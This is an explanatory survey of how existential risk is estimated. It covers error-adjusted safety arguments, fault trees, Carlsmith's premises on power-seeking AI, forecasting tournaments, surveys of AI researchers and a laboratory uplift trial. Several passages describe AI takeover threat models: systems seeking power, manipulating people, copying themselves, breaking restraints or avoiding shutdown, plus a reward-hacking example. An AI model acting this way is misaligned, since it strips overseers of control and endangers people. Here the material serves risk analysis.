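Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance that a physicist has made a mistake is vastly higher than that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to take such mistakes into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

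*P*(X) = *P*(X | A) *P*(A) + *P*(X | not A) *P*(not A).

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report estimates only *P*(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound.

Suppose a report puts the chance that an experiment will cause a catastrophe at one in a billion, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed. The overall risk then depends on how dangerous the experiment would be if the argument failed.

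| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Certain | About 1 in 1,000 |

Ord and colleagues' example is the second row, where the risk is a thousand times the report's figure. Someone with no idea what would happen if the argument failed can conclude only that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000.

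The assumed error rate is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts can also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The paper behind the supernova-based limit on strangelets has about 30 steps, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

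Ord and colleagues cite the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider as an example of a flawed argument. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the claim that our survival so far is evidence of safety. If Thomas is right that survivors can treat their survival as ordinary evidence, the correction was the mistake. Either way, specialists published an error about whether an experiment could destroy the world.

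Independent arguments can reduce the doubt. If three independent arguments each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail would be one in a billion. The LHC safety case relies on three arguments in turn, based on Hawking radiation, electric charge and dense stars. But these arguments share authors and some physics, so the chance that they all fail is probably higher than one in a billion.

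Ord and colleagues concluded that the LHC report should not be treated as conclusive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no argument for a figure that low. Their conclusion seems too cautious, because a mistake in the safety argument would not make the collider any more dangerous, and a disaster would still require physics for which nobody has evidence. The chance of disaster given a flaw is probably far below 0.15%, although nobody has a good way to calculate it.

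The formula also applies to the paper's own argument. Even if there were only a 10% chance that the argument for raising an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million was correct, the estimate would rise to about one in 10 million.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Many possible disasters involve people and machines whose behaviour no physical law describes well. Engineers often analyse such disasters with a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works backwards through its causes. An "and" gate joins causes that must all occur, and an "or" gate joins causes when any one of them is enough.

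In an invented example of a fault tree, a country launches nuclear missiles by mistake if it receives a false alarm, radar operators fail to expose the error, and commanders order a launch. The false alarm can come from a satellite fault, with a 4% chance each year, or from someone running a training exercise on the live system, with a 1% chance. The chance that neither happens is 0.96 × 0.99 = 0.9504, so the chance of a false alarm (the "or" gate) is 1 − 0.9504 = 0.0496, or about 5%. If radar operators miss the error one time in ten, and commanders then order a launch one time in ten, the chance of a mistaken launch (the "and" gate) is 0.0496 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1 in 2,000 a year.

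That calculation treats the failures as independent. Suppose instead that one year in ten brings an international crisis, when radar operators are overloaded and commanders expect an attack. Each safeguard fails 5% of the time in calm years and 55% in crisis years, so its average failure rate is still 10%.

| | Calm year | Crisis year |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 5% | 5% |
| Radar check fails | 5% | 55% |
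| Commanders order a launch | 5% | 55% |
| Mistaken launch | About 1 in 8,000 | About 1 in 67 |

The average risk, weighted by how often each kind of year occurs, is now about 1 in 620 a year. That is more than three times the first answer, although no safeguard has become less reliable on average. Dependence can also lower a risk. If the training error happened only in years that already had a satellite fault, the chance of a false alarm would fall from 5% to 4%.

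A Bayesian network handles such connections by including their common cause, here the crisis, and the probability of each event under each condition. It also lets an analyst reason backwards from an event to its likely cause. If a mistaken launch happened in this example, there would be a 93% chance that it was in a crisis year, so measures that work during a crisis would be especially valuable.

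Beard and colleagues rated Bayesian networks above fault trees for rigour and for dealing with uncertainty, but found them harder to use because users must supply a probability for each connection. When evidence is scarce, the result can depend heavily on the probabilities they choose. In their 2020 survey of the field, Beard and colleagues found fault trees for nuclear war and AI, but no Bayesian network applied directly to existential risk.

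Fault trees for AI include Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum's model of how a superintelligent system might take over. Koessler and Schuett (2023) suspect in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* that such trees are too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe could involve economic and political pressures as well as component failures. Adding these pressures would make a tree more realistic, but each would need a probability that nobody has measured.

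### Carlsmith's six premises

Estimates that start from accident data, such as those for laboratory pandemics, also use chains of probabilities. For AI, no such data exist on the crucial steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave subjective probabilities for six premises about what would happen by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or business strategy, and that make plans and understand how gaining power could help carry them out.

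| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
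| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the fourth and fifth premises probabilities well below certainty, partly because he thought people would probably see smaller failures first and could respond to them. He compared $1 trillion of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, a far smaller harm than the end of human control.

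He described the total of about 5% as unstable. Low and high probabilities for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 his own estimate had risen above 10%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Companies already sell AI systems that plan and carry out tasks, and if the first two premises are treated as settled, the other four give almost 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make a risk look too small. People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, and twelve premises at 90% each multiply to only 28%. People may also estimate later premises without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. If an AI system has already done $1 trillion of damage despite attempts to stop it, safeguards are evidently weaker than most people had hoped, and the next premise is more likely to be true than it looks today.

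Carlsmith's total also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Power-seeking systems might cause one without satisfying all six premises, for example if developers released them by accident, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He excluded catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, therefore calls his 5% a lower bound. That holds only if his six numbers are right, and any of them could be too high.

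Using fewer premises has the opposite danger, because it can hide steps that all have to happen and so make a catastrophe look too likely. Carlsmith again got about 5% with three premises, but he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so the agreement is not an independent check. He also warned that he worked on existential risk at Open Philanthropy and mostly discussed the subject with people who were already worried about it.

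The premises about power-seeking are especially contentious. They rely on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals might all pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is often useful but denies that this shows AI systems would try to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Proponents of the argument therefore have to show that AI systems would care so little about people that they would accept humanity's permanent loss of control in order to gain power.

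Thorstad grants that training can give a system the wrong goal. One program, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. But he notes that many such examples involve very simple systems. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise an absurd reading of its instructions, but a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act given a real opportunity to gain power.

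Carlsmith's decomposition lets readers calculate how much such a dispute affects the overall estimate. If Thorstad's argument persuaded someone to lower the probability of the third premise from 40% to 10% and change nothing else, the estimate would fall from 5.1% to 1.3%.

### Models that may be too complex to solve

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a mathematical model would have to contain to settle whether AI could cause human extinction. They start from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their extreme version of the law is the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a sufficiently powerful AI system pursued it without limit. They take no position on whether this hypothesis is true.

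The argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe begins with the difficulty of specifying exactly what people value. The argument continues that a system with a slightly wrong goal could gain by taking apart its surroundings for resources, that people need those surroundings to live, and that a powerful enough system would find a way around any restriction. Kovarik and colleagues identified the features a model would need for testing each step.

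A model of an AI catastrophe would need a world in which almost everything is open to change and human extinction is a possible outcome. Most games that researchers use to test AI do not meet these requirements. The model would also need at least one realistic way for the system to get round restrictions, such as manipulating people, copying itself, breaking the equipment that restrains it or discovering something its designers did not know. It could not simply give the system one button marked "help" and another marked "harm", because the difficulty of defining harm is part of the argument.

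To prove anything with the model, experts would also have to find the system's best strategies and show that no others were much better. They can do this for some versions of poker but not for the real world. Each of the other requirements makes such a proof harder. Experts could instead test the hypothesis by experiment, but that might mean building potentially dangerous systems. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

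They show only that each of their requirements seems to add difficulty, not that no solvable model could meet them all. If they are right, researchers would lack a convincing model whether or not the danger was real, so the absence of such a model is not evidence of safety or of danger. Results from simpler models also deserve caution. Alexander Turner and colleagues, for example, proved theorems showing that, in a certain sense, keeping options open is useful for most goals. Thorstad argues that these theorems do not show that AI systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale.

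Kovarik and colleagues leave open the possibility that researchers could divide the problem into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. Whether a system can get around one restriction, for example, is a much smaller question than whether AI will cause extinction. But researchers would still have to combine the answers, and the missile example shows how wrong the combined answer can be if the parts affect one another.

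Baum argues in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that estimating the probability of a risk matters only when it could change a decision. A precaution with no drawbacks is worth taking whether the risk is 1% or 40%. Most precautions against AI have drawbacks, so the size of the risk still matters.

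## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

When researchers cannot get a probability from records or models, they ask people for an estimate. Beard and colleagues reviewed probability claims about 13 kinds of hazard and found that 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including all the sources on AI.

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods from very low to high on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the little evidence there is, and uncertainty is how well it deals with doubt and bias. Accessibility is how easily a small research group can use it. Utility is how much the results help people choose and explain policies.

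| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
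| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Giving some people's answers more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

These ratings are informal judgements, so they are opinions too.

The best-known analytical argument is the doomsday argument, which uses almost no evidence about particular dangers. One version assumes that you are equally likely to be any of the people who will ever live. There is then a 95% chance that you are not among the first 5%, so the total number of people will probably be less than 20 times the number born so far. Estimates from published versions vary widely. One is that humanity has less than a 2.5% chance of dying out within 5,100 years, and another is that it has a 20% chance of doing so within a century.

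Individual opinions are just as easy to obtain, but people are often overconfident in them, especially when an estimate is attributed to them by name. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but Beard and colleagues found that few people who had published estimates of existential risk reported having had such training.

Combining many opinions can cancel out individual mistakes, but only if people judge independently. Members of a small field who attend the same conferences may make the same mistakes. Multiplying the median answers to two questions can also give a different result from multiplying each expert's answers first and then taking the median. Suppose three experts estimate the probability that somebody will build a superintelligent system, and the probability that it would then cause extinction. Ann answers 90% and 1%, Ben 50% and 50%, and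 Cara 10% and 60%. The median answers are 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives 0.9%, 25% and 6%, and the median of those is 6%.

How an interviewer asks the question also matters. When David Manheim, a risk researcher, asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to reject the idea outright. He then pressed them for a fundamental reason why it could not happen and asked what properties such a disease would need, and they gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well. One still called it impossible, but now explained that public health services would always stop the disease in time. None would let Manheim quote them, because they thought even discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations.

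Prediction markets reward people for accuracy by letting them trade on whether an event will happen. They have worked well for some very uncertain questions, but nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity would die out. The forecasting site Metaculus asks users to answer its question on human extinction in good faith. Beard and colleagues suggest using markets for near misses instead, such as a terrorist group detonating a nuclear weapon.

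In a reply summarised by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum argues that researchers cannot estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe without also studying severity. The probability of a nuclear war differs from the probability of one that ends civilisation, and the difference depends on what happens to the survivors. Baum points out that most of the claims in the review concern events that might not be severe enough to count as existential catastrophes. He also observes that the methods with the best results tend to be the hardest to use. This may explain why researchers so often publish quick personal estimates.

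### The 2022 tournament

Beard and colleagues wanted the field to use structured methods more, and noted in 2020 that no superforecasters had yet tried to estimate the probability of human extinction. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project identified them by asking more than 2,000 people to forecast world events and measuring their accuracy with a Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The best forecasters outperformed specialists and professional intelligence analysts, but their advantage shrank considerably on events more than a year away.

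The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, asked 169 superforecasters and experts about dangers as far ahead as 2100. Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But it also includes AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the two totals are probably swapped.

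Participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts and arguments in teams. The institute offered prizes for good written arguments. It could not wait for the outcomes of events after 2030, so it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predict what other experts and superforecasters will say and earn more for coming close. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards them for knowing what others believe, even if those beliefs are wrong.

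According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert in its forecasting tournament gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and counted any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

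| Risk from AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice the figure they gave AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of the figure for AI. They apparently expected some people to survive a nuclear war. In a separate survey after the tournament, they put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%. Ord had estimated the existential risk from engineered pathogens at about 3.3% over a century, more than 300 times as high, although his definition also covers catastrophes that people survive.

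Individual forecasts differed even more than the medians did. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile of forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 was about one in a million and the 95th percentile was 37%.

The experts were not a random sample of their professions, since anyone willing to spend several months debating existential risk probably already took the subject seriously. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19%.

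Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The five experts who predicted others best on AI gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. This could be a reason to trust the lower numbers, though the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

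### Why months of debate changed few minds

Hardly anyone changed their mind during the tournament, although the institute paid people for persuading others. Some participants later blamed the format. They debated in written comment threads, where a reply could take more than a week, and many of their teammates used anonymous usernames. One recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then forgetting the details before any feedback arrived. As experts dropped out, fewer people were left to defend the higher estimates. Another participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both groups stubborn.

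The arguments were also hard to settle. Participants who gave low estimates thought it would be extremely difficult to kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to hunt them down. Those who gave high estimates replied that a system might use biological weapons or new technologies, and might need to succeed only once. The most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-range questions about AI, so events in the next few years were unlikely to show which group was right.

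The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a better format. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, met eleven specialists who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks they read background material, held video calls and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

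From start to end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the discussions. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding cannot explain much of the remaining gap.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding being shut down. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations like this, while the worried group would be reassured if years of progress produced none. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one percentage point.

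The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They were much closer on the risk over the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

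Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached their continents, and feared that people would fare no better against something more intelligent. The worried group was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments.

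Readers of the report disagreed about whether that readiness was a fault. One pointed out that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the sceptics. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is evidence against it. The reply has some force, but those forecasters earned their records on questions about the next year or two, mostly in politics and economics.

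The organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly, so the two medians do not show how divided AI specialists are in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the worried participants.

### Checking the short-range forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that participants gave to the AI progress that occurred. By 2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

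| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
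| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more than experts. The experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, but there it made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters.

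Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the existing trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule that extended the trend.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero. A government therefore cannot use this record to decide whether to trust the 3% or the 0.38%. The test is limited, because participants differed little in accuracy and only a few of the questions concerned AI.

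The mistakes about AI still matter because participants' estimates of extinction risk partly depended on how fast they expected AI to develop. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. Their estimate rose to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour throughout the economy would exist by 2070. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. If these answers reflected their actual views, faster progress than expected should have raised both groups' estimates, but the groups would still have disagreed.

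Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters' median predictions were mostly right on five benchmarks related to AI research. Three-quarters of these forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that AI with human-level abilities would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their accuracy is a reason to take their short-term forecasts of AI progress seriously. It is much weaker evidence for their views on extinction, because a person can predict next year's test scores correctly and still be wrong about what powerful systems would do.

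More of the tournament's questions are due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Newer expert panels

Unlike a single tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly, so it can show how their views change. In a wave that began in April 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts on at least one measure. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

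The next wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered large-scale harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. These high figures are weak evidence of existential risk, because one fatal error in an air traffic control system could meet the threshold.

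The institute asked experts to forecast the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity under different assumptions about the rate of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
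|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave governments and societies less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt effective safeguards before one killed so many people.

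These conditional forecasts are more useful than a single total because readers can apply their own view of how fast AI is moving. An overall figure also requires the probability of each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%. With the remaining 49% somewhere in between, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would come to between about 4% and 8%. A reader objected that the announcement had misreported the answers about these scenarios. The calculation also combines medians and averages from different surveys.

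These forecasts also depend on how events are defined. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count as such a restriction, because the models were already on the market.

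The institute also ran a panel in 2025 on whether AI would make biological attacks or accidents more likely. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but a model that already existed matched the virologists when researchers tested it, so the experts had misjudged the part of the question that researchers could check. Finding out whether such a model helps someone make a weapon requires experiments rather than forecasts.

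### Surveys of AI researchers

Panels and tournaments use small groups who spend hours on their answers, while surveys reach many more researchers but usually get quick responses. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its 2022 survey covered two publication venues and had 738 respondents. The 2023 survey covered six venues and had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited.

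AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* illustrates how sensitive the answers are to wording. Researchers asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction gave a median of 5%. Others, asked only about extinction caused by people failing to control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though the more specific event cannot be more likely than the general one. AI Impacts suggests that the difference might be an accident, since separate groups answered the two questions and people tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%. If so, the survey cannot distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% risk.

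The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed the public alongside its tournament. People who gave their answers as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who used percentages. People may favour numbers between 1 and 99 when they answer in percentages. One of the institute's staff thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, because they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousandth as large would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

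Critics have also questioned who answers these surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the AI Impacts surveys with effective altruism's interest in extinction, which critics believe distracts from discrimination, invasions of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. Researchers who worry about extinction may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. The broader 2023 sample offers some reassurance, since researchers from the four added venues held views similar to those from the original two, but it could not show what nonrespondents believed.

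In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in more than 90 countries. The team asked them "What worries you most about AI?" rather than asking for a probability. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, existential risk was not the main answer. This does not contradict the AI Impacts results, because someone can believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

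The London survey also found that four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% supported it (Tech Brew, 2025). Opposition may have grown since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. One would expect fewer people to favour a slowdown than to oppose maximum speed, since it is the stronger position. But the two surveys asked different questions of different people, and either might explain the difference.

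A view held by most survey respondents can also be a minority view among the researchers invited. For example, if 15% of invited researchers respond, and 55% of respondents but only 30% of non-respondents favour a slowdown, then about 34% of all those invited favour one.

### Should governments use these numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters rely on personal judgement because they have no earlier cases to count and no physical laws to calculate from. Narayanan and Kapoor object that stating a guess as a number makes it look like a measurement.

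Much of the evidence from the tournament supports them. Well-informed people gave estimates that differed by a factor of thousands, the public's answers changed enormously with the form of the question, and accuracy on short-range questions was not a guide to whose forecasts to trust. The institute may learn more in 2030, but even a perfect record of forecasting AI benchmarks would not show that someone can estimate the probability of extinction.

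Defenders of these estimates reply that governments cannot avoid such judgements. Beard and colleagues argue that anyone who sets priorities between dangers, or weighs a technology's benefits against its risks, has to compare probabilities. Even if a government refuses to state a probability, its decisions will imply one.

Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and that the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. The measure is worth the cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%, because 0.1% × 10% × $100 trillion is $10 billion. A government that rejects it as too expensive is implicitly treating the probability as lower than that. The tournament's AI experts put the probability at 12% and its superforecasters put it at 2.13%, so either estimate would justify the measure. If the measure cost $500 billion, the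 probability would have to exceed 5%, and only the experts' estimate would justify it.

Poor estimates can therefore be good enough for some decisions and useless for others. When the institute asked tournament participants how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, despite their eightfold disagreement about extinction. It also asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these dangers. In the final survey, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk, while experts still gave the most to AI.

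The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of more than 100 people who work in American national security. Of these, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Respondents who agreed about the risk could still give different answers, because the answer also depends on how much risk they would accept to keep the United States ahead.

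Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a median from one of these surveys should not decide an expensive policy when a slightly different question could have produced another answer. Their objection is weaker when the policy would be worthwhile at every serious estimate. Beard and colleagues recommend that researchers follow the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which rates the likelihood of an event separately from its confidence in the evidence. Researchers reporting on AI could then give the tournament's median estimates for extinction by 2100, which range from 0.38% to 3%, and rate their confidence in any figure in that range as low.

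## Experiments on AI systems and biological safeguards

Researchers can test individual steps in a chain of events that might lead to human extinction. They cannot run a trial to find out how likely extinction is, because there is only one humanity and therefore no control group. For an engineered pandemic, they can measure whether AI helps an untrained person do laboratory work, or whether a company that makes DNA notices a dangerous order. For a loss of control over AI, they can check whether a system breaks its developers' rules to finish a task.

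These experiments cannot safely reproduce the dangers they study. Trials of laboratory skill therefore use harmless materials, and most tests of AI systems take place in simulated settings. These substitutes make it harder to apply the results to a real attack or loss of control.

### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a tool, compared with people who don't have it. To measure it, researchers usually give one group an AI model and the internet, and another group the internet alone. The internet-only group is essential because much biological knowledge is already public, and a model that only repeats it adds little.

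The first studies of this kind tested planning rather than laboratory work. In early 2024 OpenAI gave biological questions to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use the company's GPT-4 model as well as the internet. Average accuracy scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. That year, researchers at RAND also had teams plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Both studies tested much weaker models than today's, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. A good written plan is also poor evidence that its author could carry it out.

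*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

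The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

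The interval is so wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 successes. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none.

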